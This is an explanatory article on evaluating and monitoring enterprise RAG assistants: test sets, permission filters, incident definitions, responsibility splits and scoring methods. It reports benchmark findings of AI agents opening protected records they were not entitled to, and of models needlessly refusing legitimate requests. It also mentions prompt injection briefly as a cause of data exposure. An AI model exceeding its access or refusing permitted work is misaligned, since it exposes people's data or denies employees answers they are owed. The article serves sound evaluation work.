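# Testing and Monitoring Enterprise AI Assistants Before and After Release

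## How an enterprise assistant works and what can be measured

An enterprise assistant is a chat system that uses a language model to answer employees' questions, usually from the organisation's own documents and data. Some companies buy one ready-made, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, PowerPoint and Microsoft's other office programs. Others build their own on a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Employees use these systems to look up HR rules, search old support tickets or find a paragraph in a manual.

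Enterprise assistants typically use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software first finds relevant passages and the model then answers from them. A general-purpose model has no reliable knowledge of one company's leave policy, and replacing a document is much easier than retraining a model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 practitioners, who gave this as one of their reasons for building RAG systems. However, RAG adds more parts to the system, and a wrong answer can start in any of them.

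### One question, step by step

Suppose an employee in the Dublin office of an international company asks its AI assistant, "How much parental leave do I get?" Questions like this are common. *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs* (Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues, 2024) reports that five of the ten most frequent questions for an HR chatbot, developed by the software company SAP with the Technical University of Munich, concerned leave or holiday.

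**Identity.** The system first has to establish who is asking. For Copilot, Microsoft applies the sign-in rules the organisation has set for its other Microsoft services, including multifactor authentication. The employee's identity determines which documents they may read and which country's rules apply. If the staff directory still lists an employee in Munich after they have moved to another country, the answer will be wrong even if every later step works correctly.

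The software then searches for passages about parental leave. A common method converts each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It converts the question in the same way and picks the nearest documents. The obvious failure is that the search misses the right passage. SAP's collection held roughly 50,000 HR articles, many of them near-copies that differed by a few words, a region or an entire section. A search model trained on SAP's own data ranked the correct article first for only 22% of test questions, and a general-purpose OpenAI embedding did so for 11%. Both figures also count as correct any article that differed from the right one by fewer than 100 character edits.

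The answers were much better than those numbers suggest. A domain expert rated GPT-4's answers 4.4 out of 5 for truthfulness, even though the model received only the top-ranked article for each question. Afzal and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the near-copies, since the "wrong" article often contained the right information, and partly to the model filling in from its own knowledge. The second explanation is a concern for questions about parental leave, because a model that falls back on general knowledge will be right only if the company's policy is typical. The evidence is also thin, with one expert, 100 samples and models that are now several generations old.

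**Permission filter.** The system should drop anything this employee may not read. Microsoft describes Copilot's search as limited to material that the signed-in user already has permission to open. SAP's chatbot had a different filter, which kept only articles relevant to the employee's country, region or employment status. Permission is separate from relevance. Our Dublin employee may be allowed to read the German leave policy even though it is the wrong policy for them. The system should also drop a colleague's leave application that the employee may not read, however relevant it is to the question.

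A working filter can still expose sensitive files if the permissions are wrong. If someone once shared a folder of HR case files with the whole company, a filter that respects existing permissions will let those files through. This problem, where access permissions are wider than anyone intended, is called oversharing. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for a governance layer around company AI systems, adds that search by meaning can bring up sensitive material that older applications would have kept out of view. It recommends that the filter consider the purpose of a request as well as who made it, which is sensible but much harder to implement than a list of who may open what.

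**Passages to the model.** The software combines the remaining passages with the question and a set of standing instructions, and sends them to the language model. An outdated policy can cause a wrong answer at this step. For example, the intranet may still hold both a 2023 policy that gives 16 weeks and a 2026 policy that gives 20. If the search returns the older one, the model can summarise it faithfully and still tell the employee they get four weeks less than they do.

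Sometimes there is no right passage to send. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives the invented example of an HR bot whose policy document does not cover adoption leave. An employee asks about it, HR answers by email, and three weeks later another employee asks the bot the same question. Better search would not help, because the answer exists only in that email.

**Answer with citations.** The model writes a reply, and the assistant shows links to the documents behind it. Microsoft presents these citations as something the user can check. The failure to look for is an unsupported claim, such as a reply that promises 20 weeks at full pay when the policy grants 20 weeks without promising full pay. A link to the correct policy makes that reply more convincing, even though the claim about pay is still unsupported. Groundedness is the degree to which the retrieved passages support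 an answer's claims. An answer can be fully grounded and still wrong, like the 16-week answer above.

SAP instructed the model to admit when it did not know an answer and to send the employee to HR with a ticket. This was meant to prevent invented answers, but it also makes needless refusals possible, in which the employee gets a ticket even though the passage with the answer was available.

**Trace.** Finally, the system stores a record of the request. A full trace holds the question, the passages retrieved, the model and prompt versions, any tool calls (actions the assistant took in other software) and the answer. Copilot keeps prompts and responses in a chat history that the user can reread or delete. This is enough for the user, but an investigator needs more. *AGL-1* proposes that every search record the query, the user's identity, the permission decision and the reason for it, and the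 identity and version of each source. The source version is the most important of these details, because without it nobody can later tell whether the assistant used the old leave policy or misread the new one. Those two faults have different owners and remedies.

### Offline and online evaluation

Offline evaluation means running an assistant on a prepared set of questions, without live users. The tester writes down the parental-leave question, the employee's country and the correct answer, then asks two versions of the assistant the question. Because the question and the documents stay fixed, a difference in results probably comes from the change between versions. The tester can also check steps separately, such as whether the search found the 2026 policy, whether the filter removed the case files, and whether the passages support each claim. People, fixed rules or a second model can score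 the results.

Even under identical conditions, however, language models can give different answers to the same input, so one pass is weak evidence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the arithmetic in a January 2026 guide to testing AI agents. If a system succeeds on 75% of attempts, the chance that three attempts in a row all succeed is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. The second number matters to an HR department because many employees will ask the same leave question, and each of them needs the right answer.

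Online evaluation measures an assistant on the questions real users ask, which are rarely as tidy as prepared ones. A user might type "pat leave dublin contractor??", for example. Live use also involves real permissions, which become disorganized over time. Tests run from a single account don't show what a payroll clerk or a temporary contractor would see. Production also shows whether users then open the cited policy, rephrase the question, or give up and write to HR.

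*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It concludes that controlled tests before release cannot account for the dynamics of real use. It sorts monitoring after release into six categories, ranging from whether the system still works as intended to its wider effects on people.

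In production, there is usually no reference answer for checking the assistant's reply to a new question. The employee who received the 16-week answer may click the thumbs-up button without knowing whether it is correct. Anthropic also notes that live signals are noisy, that user feedback is sparse and comes from a self-selected few, and that problems reach users before the developers hear of them. Several of the practitioners whom Brehme and colleagues interviewed tracked the number of daily requests as a sign of acceptance. This is a fair measure of adoption, but it would look just as good if the leave answers were wrong.

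So each method makes up for some of the other's weaknesses, and the two can overlap. *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Adobe samples real questions from its assistant for marketing staff at client companies, has experts label them, and sets some aside to replay against new versions before launch. The replay is an offline evaluation that uses questions from production, so the wording is realistic, but it cannot show how a user would have reacted to the new answer.

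### Errors, incidents and vulnerabilities

An error is a wrong output or action. An incident is an event in use that caused harm, or exposed people or data to it, and calls for a response. For example, an assistant might tell an employee that they get 16 weeks of leave when the current policy gives 20. If the employee checks the policy and sees the right figure, the wrong answer is only an error. If the employee relies on the answer and returns to work four weeks early, there has been an incident. Showing a colleague's medical certificate to someone with no right to see it is also an incident, even if no harm follows.

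Published definitions differ on where this line falls. *Name it to tame it* explains that the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an "AI incident" only if it causes actual harm, and uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's list of harms includes breaches of legal obligations that protect labour rights, so a wrong answer that caused someone to lose statutory leave could well qualify. The security definition in NIST's *Computer Security Incident* is wider and includes "actual or potential jeopardy" to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Under that definition, the exposed certificate counts as an incident without proof that anyone was harmed.

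Companies that sell assistants have a reason to define "incident" even more broadly. Maharaj and colleagues point out that a paying customer could regard any inaccurate response as a potential incident. Adobe therefore ranks errors by whether the user can notice and work around them, and ranks answers that look right but are wrong highest. This ranking helps in deciding what to fix first, but the number of top-ranked errors doesn't show how many people were harmed. Comparing one company's "incidents" with another's is close to meaningless until both have said which definition they use.

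A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to harm, whether or not it has yet done so. NIST includes weaknesses that someone might trigger by accident as well as those an attacker might exploit. Accidental triggers matter a great deal for enterprise assistants because an employee asking an innocent question about leave can stumble into an overshared folder. If a tester finds the folder first and there is no sign that anyone else has opened it, the company has a vulnerability. It has an incident if traces show that the assistant quoted from the folder to six people last month. Without traces, the company knows it has a vulnerability but cannot rule out an incident.

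### Who controls what

Three parties usually contribute to an assistant's answer. The model provider trains the language model and decides when to update or retire it. The assistant's vendor builds the search, the filter, the standing instructions and the interface. The deploying organisation supplies the documents, sets the permissions and decides who can use the assistant. One company can fill two of these roles. For example, SAP built its HR chatbot for its own staff, using models from OpenAI.

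The division of responsibility depends on the type of product. For ready-made assistants such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole technical stack, including the model's life cycle. A customer that builds an assistant on Microsoft's AI platform shares responsibility for choosing, tuning and integrating the model. Microsoft advises organisations to start with a ready-made assistant because it requires less expertise. That is probably right for most of them, though the advice also favours Microsoft's more complete product. The drawback, according to *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, is that customers have limited visibility into the model's behaviour and depend on the provider's safety systems. Customers are still responsible for governing their own data, because a vendor cannot know, for example, that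 the 2023 leave policy should have been removed from the intranet.

The model provider, the vendor and HR each have only part of the information needed to check the 16-week answer. The provider, if its contract lets it look, sees a prompt containing a policy and a reply that matches it, so nothing appears wrong. The vendor may be able to see that the search ranked one document above another, but it can't tell which is in force. HR knows which is in force but may never see the conversation. Rao and colleagues report the same pattern across the industry, with developers, hosts and providers each holding partial information. Even parties willing to share more may be unable to, because activity logs can contain personal data, and privacy commitments to business customers may forbid passing them on.

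CoSAI proposes splitting the system into components and giving each exactly one accountable party. In its example, a customer-facing chatbot exposes personal data after a prompt injection, which is text placed in content the assistant reads that the model wrongly treats as instructions. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility, the platform provider for keeping customers' systems separate, the application developer for the missing safeguards, and the deploying organisation for how it classified the data and what it let the chatbot access. But CoSAI's table for ready-made assistants marks the data, application and platform layers as shared between customer and provider, so a customer still has to settle in its contract who investigates first and who must hand over which records. Participants in NIST's workshops were still asking who should monitor and who should fix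 the problems found through monitoring.

### What outsiders get to see

Most failures of internal assistants happen out of public view. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that companies lack incentives to report incidents, that much of the relevant information is proprietary, and that incident tracking depends heavily on news coverage. The public record therefore overrepresents dramatic leaks relative to routine, repeated mistakes, such as wrong answers about leave entitlements. Published failures also cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because outsiders do not know how many questions the assistants answered or how many errors went unnoticed.

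Much of the remaining evidence comes from vendors, who know their systems best but also sell them. Microsoft's pages on Copilot explain how permissions are supposed to limit its answers but don't measure how often they do. Maharaj and colleagues at Adobe are unusually frank about their method, but they left the values off a graph of usage and annotation volumes, citing privacy. SAP also had to keep its data private. Independent research helps, within limits. Brehme and colleagues found their 13 interviewees through their own professional network, and 12 of the 13 rated their systems as short of full operational readiness in spring 2025. Most of those teams had little production history to disclose.

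## Building a test set before release

A test set is the list of prepared questions that an offline evaluation runs on. Each entry needs the question, who is asking, the correct answer and the passage that supports it. In our Dublin example, the asker is a permanent employee in Ireland, the answer is 20 weeks and the passage comes from the 2026 policy. Without the passage, nobody can tell whether a wrong answer came from a failed search or a misread document.

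### Where the questions come from

Morgan Stanley, a US bank, is one of the few companies whose tests of an internal assistant are public in any detail. Its assistant, which went live in September 2023, answers financial advisers' questions from about 100,000 research reports and other documents (Fortune, 2023). Most of what outsiders know about the testing comes from vendors. Kaitlin Elliott, who led the bank's generative AI team, described it on a podcast by Scale AI, which sells data and AI services to businesses. Mishra (2025) published the transcript as *How Morgan Stanley deploys AI that actually works*. The other account, *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, is by OpenAI, which supplied the model. Elliott joined OpenAI in May 2026, according to *Kaitlin Elliot ’12*, a profile by her former college, Providence.

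Elliott's team first asked the assistant procedural questions, such as how to open an account for a client. The answers looked good, but nobody on the team was a financial adviser, so they couldn't tell whether a missing step was critical. The bank then set up a lab where advisers and their support staff asked their own questions and rated the replies. The team sorted the bad replies into inaccurate, incomplete and invented ones. Once the assistant cited its sources, the experts could also judge whether it had picked the right document, and many of the faults turned out to be search problems.

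Experts are needed to judge answers, but they are less good at predicting what people will ask. The bank spent several years writing 10,000 frequently asked questions for an earlier assistant, which could still answer only 10 to 20% of employees' questions. Before launch, a company can collect real questions from an old chatbot, the intranet's search box or HR tickets, after removing personal details. The answers to some of these questions will go out of date. For example, one of the Morgan Stanley questions in Fortune's report is about the outlook for a Federal Reserve rate rise, and a reference answer from last month would be no use for testing.

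Generated questions fill the gaps, usually by starting from the answer. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* describes this for a public-service assistant. The 2026 paper's developers picked answer passages from each topic on a government website, wrote one plain question for each of the 146 passages, and had a language model produce a wordier version of each. The wordier half is worth having because phrasing makes a large difference. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, wrote 500 questions about roughly 500,000 synthetic documents from an invented company. With keyword search, the system answered 79% of the basic questions correctly, but only 45% of those with roundabout phrasing that shared few words with the document. (Several of the team work for Onyx, an AI software vendor.)

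### Reference answers and supporting passages

A reply is easier to score if the tester splits the reference answer into separate facts. Sun and colleagues do this, so a reply that gives the 20 weeks but omits the notice period would get partial credit for completeness. For some questions they add negative facts, which catch the error an assistant would make if it read a similar but wrong document. In the leave example, the negative fact would be that the entitlement is not 16 weeks.

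The tester also marks the passages that support each answer. *CoverSynth*, a test generator from Scale AI (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), uses software to confirm that every marked quotation appears word for word in its source. This catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation may still fail to answer the question. The researchers therefore gave a separate model only the marked passages and asked it the questions. On a collection of IBM support notes, the model correctly answered 72% of the CoverSynth questions and 61% of those in a test set made by people. Some apparent failures in any such test therefore come from flaws in the answer key.

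Large collections make this worse, because another document may answer the question as well or better. When a system finds a document missing from Sun and colleagues' answer key, three model judges (language models that grade another system's output) vote on whether to add it. Sun and colleagues save corrections for the next version of the test set, so that scores within one version stay comparable. A company also needs someone responsible for updating its answer key whenever a policy changes.

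### Roles, languages and document types

A test set of 300 good questions can still miss most of a company's documents. Sharma and colleagues grouped the passages of five document collections by topic and found that existing test sets had no questions for 31 to 59% of the groups. Their question generator spreads questions across documents, user roles and kinds of task, such as looking up a fact, checking whether a case satisfies a rule, or reconciling two sources that disagree. Questions of the last kind would catch an assistant that finds two conflicting leave policies and picks the older one.

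For 91% of the human-written questions on one collection, all the search systems tested found every marked document. The same was true for only 12% of the generated questions. A test set that every system passes doesn't help a company choose between them. Harder questions are not necessarily more realistic, though. A model inferred the user roles from the documents, so a company should check those roles against its own staff directory. *WinSyn* (2026) generates company email and questions about it, but its developers did not measure how closely the email resembles real company data.

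The test set needs separate entries for language. Morgan Stanley added translation tests for multilingual clients, according to OpenAI. For the leave assistant, the tester would ask the same question in every language employees use, even when the policy exists only in English. The test set also needs to cover different document types, because a sentence in a wiki page is much easier to find than the same sentence in a meeting transcript or a scanned form.

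### Questions the documents cannot answer

A test set with only answerable questions rewards an assistant that always answers and makes failures harder to diagnose. *RECTIFY* (2026), a tool for repairing RAG systems, comes with 100 questions, 16 of which have no answer in its documents. Because the developers know which questions these are, they can tell whether a search missed the evidence or there was none to find.

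Sharma and colleagues distinguish four kinds of question that an assistant should not answer as asked. The leave examples here are invented.

| Kind | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the documents | "How much adoption leave do I get?", when no policy covers it | Decline, explain why and point to HR |
| False premise | "Now that parental leave is down to 12 weeks, can I split it?" | Correct the premise |
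| Missing detail | "How much leave do I get?" | Ask which kind of leave |
| Ambiguous reference | "Does the Dublin agreement cover me?", when there are two | Ask which agreement |

To make an unanswerable question, the software changes one thing about an answerable one. One model then confirms that the question has the intended fault, and another tries to answer it from the documents. The question enters the set only if that attempt fails. The resulting questions closely resemble answerable ones, which makes them much better tests than questions on an unrelated subject. Models had particular trouble recognising the last two kinds in the table.

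For the first kind, all three systems that Sun and colleagues tested scored 100% on the 20 questions whose answers were missing from the documents. But Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) got a very different result in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the systems they compared.

The team took 1,000 short factual questions from a public test set and collected one web document for each. They then loaded the same documents into RAG products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. When they checked the documents, they found that 18 did not contain the answer. They had not planned these gaps, but they kept the documents as "knowledge-gap canaries". They asked each product every question three times, which gave 54 attempts per product at the gap questions.

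A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and declining scored 0. If a system has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. Any answer to a gap question also lost 4 points, even if it was true, because the documents did not support it.

| Product | Correct, all questions | Correct when it answered | Declined | Gap questions answered | Average score |
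|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 98.0% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 | 0.862 |
| Google (Gemini) | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 | 0.767 |

Google's product ranked first on ordinary accuracy, but it also answered almost every question that its documents could not support. It got 33 of those 53 answers right, presumably from what the model had learned in training. A model would not have learned a company's private leave policy that way, so it would probably make up answers about one. Do Rosario and colleagues say they did not test this hypothesis.

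The researchers' commercial interest deserves some weight, but it doesn't invalidate the study. Their product came last on the combined score, and they published the logs. However, their product did best on the gap questions named in the paper's title, where it beat OpenAI's by one question out of 18. They also discovered afterwards that the OpenAI and Google products had been instructed to decline when the documents lacked an answer, while their own had not. The ranking also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Google's product comes second when a wrong answer loses 1 point and last when it loses 9. A company has to set that penalty based on its own costs, since every needless refusal creates an HR ticket.

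The systems in one study declined every time, while those in the other often did not. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the answers for all three of Sun and colleagues' systems and for the OpenAI product here, so the model alone does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the first study asked about an invented company and the second about the real world, where the model could already offer a plausible answer, though prompts and search methods also differed. A tester should therefore include questions that the documents don't answer but general knowledge seems to, such as one about Irish statutory leave when the documents cover only the company's own scheme.

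### Questions the user may not have answered

Permission tests need a test account for each role and a label marking each question as allowed or forbidden. *ARBITER* (2025) uses synthetic data, including 128 questions that the assistant should answer, because companies rarely release real documents with their access rules. Tests need allowed questions because an assistant that refuses everything would pass a test made only of forbidden ones.

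Needless refusals are easy to overlook. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) deals with assistants that turn a question into a database query. A sales analyst might have access to sales figures but not to employee records. A program that checks each query can block forbidden ones, but it cannot detect when the assistant refuses a question it could have answered or misses a permitted way of answering it.

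A refusal is also weak evidence that the permission filter worked. The model may have received the forbidden passage and left it out of its answer. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect RAG systems, distinguishes between retrieving restricted documents and expressing their content in answers. The tester should check the list of retrieved passages as well as the reply. The wording of the question also matters. The survey cites a study in which the share of confidential material that filters caught fell to about 74% when users left out the project's name.

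The most demanding test design, used in *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), gives an AI agent the same request in two versions of a company's records, one where the facts permit the request (for example, a customer has consented to sharing their data) and one where they don't. The agent passes the pair only if it completes the work in the permitted version and causes no violation in the other. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the 100 pairs. Two Gemini 4 configurations opened protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden cases, while two GPT-6.2 configurations refused between 32% and 45% of legitimate requests. Testing only one version of each request would have missed one of these problems.

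Those figures do not carry over directly to a chat assistant because Zhao and Lin selected hard tasks and their agents could open records that the requester had no right to see. A working search filter blocks such records, so the model does not have to decide whether to open them. Testers can still easily borrow the paired design by requesting the same leave case file once as the HR officer handling it and once as a colleague.

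### What generated tests find

*RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can write the documents, questions and reference answers, run the tests, and score them with a model judge. The software cuts each document into sections and writes some questions about the passages with the worst readability scores, on the assumption that models misread dense text more often. It writes others about information the document does not contain, and the rest about sections that no earlier question has covered.

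The team ran 3,000 of these questions on 24 combinations of language model and embedding model, 72,000 runs in all. For comparison, they ran 3,000 questions from a simpler generator that used the same documents but followed no strategy. RAG-TESTER exposed 21,633 failures, 6.6% more than the baseline's 20,293. The net gain came entirely from OpenAI's models, on which RAG-TESTER exposed 8,880 failures and the baseline 7,132. On models that anyone can download, the baseline exposed more, 13,161 against 12,753. The baseline also exposed more failures in four of the 24 combinations, all three that used Llama 3.2 and one that used Gemma 3.

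Maiztegui and colleagues attribute the Llama result to the model's weakness, since it fails so often that even random questions expose errors. That would explain a tie, but Llama failed more of the baseline's questions (58 to 59%) than RAG-TESTER's (40 to 53%). Perhaps a weak model often replies that it doesn't know, which is the correct response to an unanswerable question, but the team did not test this.

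The 6.6% gain is also small compared with the scoring errors. In a sample of 382 reported failures, 19.4% were false alarms, and larger models made almost all of those checks. If the two generators caused false alarms at slightly different rates, the gap could disappear. In each test, the assistant searched only one document, so it never had to choose between near-copies, which SAP's HR chatbot had to do. The models tested were small or old, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

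The comparison of documents is more convincing. Half of the 60 documents were real PDFs from the internet, and a model wrote the other half. RAG-TESTER found 13,450 failures on the real documents and 8,183 on the generated ones, and the real ones had more failures in every combination. Real PDFs have tables, odd layouts and jargon that the generated files mostly lacked. So a company can generate questions fairly safely, but it should ask them about its own documents.

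### Test data that is cleaner than real data

Tests built from real documents can still be unrealistic. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes this problem in a code scanner rather than a chat assistant. The scanner flags strings that may be passwords or keys left in code by mistake, and a model judges whether each one is a real credential.

GitHub found that when real code had several suspicious strings close together, the model could give a plausible explanation of the wrong one. Test examples with only one suspicious string don't reveal this failure. Similarly, a test of an HR assistant could miss errors if it gave the model only the correct policy, when in use the model would also receive the 2023 version and a German one.

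Labels taken from production can also mislead. A developer may close an alert because it was false, but also because they replaced the credential, accepted the risk or needed to get on with other work. Similarly, a closed HR ticket doesn't prove that the answer in it was right. GitHub reviewed important and ambiguous cases by hand and supplemented realistic data with synthetic examples of rare cases. It reports 95% fewer false alarms on its offline test data, with the share of real credentials caught staying within a preset limit. It gives no figure from live use and treats the offline result as grounds for starting an online experiment.

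### How many questions are enough

Morgan Stanley settled on a test set of 500 questions. Elliott's team reran them whenever it changed the search rules or the prompt, to check for regressions (losses of quality caused by a change). OpenAI says the bank runs such a suite daily. The team had earlier tried a thousand questions with an automatic measure of text similarity but learned nothing useful from the results, so people did much of the checking.

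The bank also gave the assistant and a human expert an hour each to answer about 25 questions. Only the assistant finished, and Elliott considered its answers much better. This persuaded the bank's leadership to continue, but 25 timed questions are weak evidence about accuracy. A nine-month pilot followed, and The Decoder's *Morgan Stanley launches OpenAI chatbot for investment advice* reports that 1,000 advisers took part in the testing. Elliott said her team would feel comfortable releasing a tool that gave good answers about 80% of the time.

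A few hundred test questions can establish whether an assistant is right 80% of the time, but they will usually miss rare, serious errors. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and a tester draws 300 questions at random from those that employees ask. The chance that the test finds no serious errors is 0.999^300, or about 74%. If employees ask 10,000 questions a day after release, the assistant will give about ten seriously wrong answers a day.

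The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 answers is (1 − *p*)^300, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The upper 95% bound after zero failures in 300 is therefore about 1%, and a 1% failure rate would mean 100 bad answers a day. Medical researchers use a shortcut for this bound, the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives as 3/*n* for sample sizes *n* larger than 30. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 questions without a failure. For the 20 unanswerable questions on which every system scored 100%, the exact formula gives a bound of about 14%.

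Even the 1% bound holds only if the 300 questions are a random sample of live traffic and the scorer catches every failure. A constructed test set is not a random sample, because experts wrote some of the questions, software generated others, some came from past incidents, and the tester added unanswerable ones on purpose. Suppose contractors ask 4% of live questions and the assistant gets half of those wrong because it applies the rules for permanent staff. The overall failure rate is then at least 2%, or 200 bad answers a day. A test set without contractors could pass 300 out of 300, and adding thousands more questions from permanent staff would not reveal the problem. A deliberately difficult set can instead make an assistant look worse than it is in use.

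Some researchers also use the answers that pass to estimate the risk of failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) scores how close each test question comes to causing a failure, and extrapolates from the highest scores. When misuse forecasts were extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This method can reveal danger before any failure has occurred, but its forecasts may be inaccurate when live use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026), as it would with the contractors.

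A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time developers fix the failures and run the set again, the score rises, partly because the system now fits those particular questions too closely, a problem called overfitting. The usual protection is a holdout set, which developers do not use while building and keep for the final check before release. Maharaj and colleagues list reducing the risk of overfitting among the aims of Adobe's evaluation framework.

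## Scoring answers with people, rules and model judges

After the assistant answers the test questions, testers score its search and its answers separately so that developers know which of the two to fix.

### Measuring the search and the answer

Suppose the answer key for the Dublin employee's question marks two passages. One is the paragraph of the 2026 policy that grants 20 weeks, and the other is a page of application instructions, which include giving six weeks' notice through the HR portal. The search returns five passages. It finds the application page but returns the 2023 policy instead of the 2026 one, along with three pages about other kinds of leave.

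The assistant replies: "You get 16 weeks of parental leave. You need to give six weeks' notice. Apply in the HR portal." It links the first sentence to the 2023 policy and the second to the application page, but gives no link for the third.

| Measure | Formula | This answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 5 | marked passages in the first 5 results ÷ all marked passages | 1/2 |
| Precision at 5 | marked passages in the first 5 results ÷ 5 | 1/5 |
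| Groundedness | claims that the retrieved passages support ÷ all claims | 3/3 |
| Correctness | reference facts the answer gets right ÷ all reference facts | 2/3 |
| Citation precision | total support score ÷ number of citations | 2/2 |
| Citation recall | total support score ÷ number of sentences | 2/3 |
| Correct refusal | unanswerable questions declined ÷ all unanswerable questions | does not apply |

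The first two measures are specific forms of recall at *k* and precision at *k*, where *k* is the number of results the tester looks at. The citation formulas come from *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), which checks one citation per sentence and scores it 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Unhelpful citations lower precision, and missing citations lower recall. Correct refusal needs to be reported with the share of answerable questions that the assistant wrongly declines.

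The reply gets full marks for groundedness and citation precision, even though the figure of 16 weeks is out of date. The correctness score of two-thirds is still too high, because the one wrong fact is the one the employee asked about. A tester should also record a pass or fail on the main fact. The recall score shows that half of the evidence never reached the model, which is where to look for the cause.

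Grounded but wrong answers can be common. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran ten language models on 1,680 questions about a simulated retail business. Of the 16,800 answers, 11,202 made only claims that the retrieved evidence supported, but 4,145 of these 11,202 (37%) were wrong. Many of the questions were hard. One asked for the average rating of the seller who advertised a particular product, so a system could accurately report the rating of the wrong seller. The share should be lower for simple questions about leave, but a company that measured only groundedness would not know how many of its grounded answers were wrong.

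Choi and colleagues also tested their system by giving it the right evidence for each question. On the hardest questions, accuracy rose from 22–38%, depending on the type of data, to at least 97%. A company can run the same test by giving the model the marked passages directly. If the model then answers correctly, the search caused the original error.

### Rules

The cheapest scorer is a program that compares a number or date in the reply with the reference answer, or checks that the reply contains a link. It gives the same result every time, and Anthropic calls code-based grading the fastest and most reliable method.

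Rules, however, cannot score every answer. Choi and colleagues used them for answers that were numbers, dates, names or lists. Overall accuracy was 46.8% when scored by rules and 47.3% when scored by a model judge, so there was little reason to pay for a judge. But the other 35% of answers were free text, which rules could not match to a single correct form.

Strict rules can also reject a right answer in unexpected wording, such as "twenty weeks" for "20 weeks". Looser rules that count shared words can accept a wrong answer, because "You get 16 weeks" and "You get 20 weeks" differ by only one word. Microsoft's *Implement LLM-as-judge evaluation for multi-agent systems* gives this as a reason to use model judges, since measures of text similarity don't check whether the meaning is right.

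### People

Evaluation was mostly manual among the 13 practitioners Brehme and colleagues interviewed. Six worked at large companies, four at medium-sized ones and three at small ones, in fields ranging from banking software to media. The interviews took place between April and June 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers transcribed them and sorted the statements into categories.

Eight interviewees described checking answers by hand, and only two had automated the work. One of those two could do so easily because the system's output was either right or wrong. The other used a language model to grade qualities such as accuracy and tone. In the manual checks, two teams used a fixed set of test questions, and most testers relied on their own experience rather than defined criteria. Brehme and colleagues suggest that companies lacked test sets for their own fields, which are expensive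 to build and quickly go out of date.

This sample is too small to estimate an industry-wide percentage. Model judges have also improved since spring 2025, so automated grading is probably more common now.

Human grading is slow. If an expert needs three minutes per answer, grading 500 answers takes 25 hours, and grading the next version takes another 25. People also make mistakes. Thakur and colleagues compared human graders with OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers from 45 RAG systems. Both assigned one of three labels to the same 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its cited passage, and they agreed on 56% of them. GPT-4o found no support in 18% of the pairs, while the human graders found none in 35%, which makes the model look too lenient.

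When another person regraded 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the original human graders, they sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original grader about a third of the time. Some of the original graders had overlooked a sentence in the middle of a passage or relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o had sometimes ignored the end of a sentence or given partial credit to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme. One regrader is weak evidence and GPT-4o is an old model, but these errors show that human labels need checking too.

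For a second batch, the graders saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and exact agreement rose to 72%. The topics were different, but some of the increase probably came from graders deferring to the model. People who label answers to check a judge should not see the judge's labels first.

How well graders agree also depends on what they have to decide. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two people checked software specifications against 852 specific criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them. A single model verdict agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time. Agreement was looser in *InsightPro* (2026), where three experts scored research ideas. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 (1 would be perfect), and GPT-6 Astra's correlation with the experts was 0.59.

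In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated answers to management questions from 1 to 5. The average correlation between their ratings was only 0.16, partly because nearly all the scores were close to the top of the scale. So a company will get more useful labels by asking a specific question, such as "Does the answer give the right number of weeks?", than by asking for a quality score out of five.

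### Model judges

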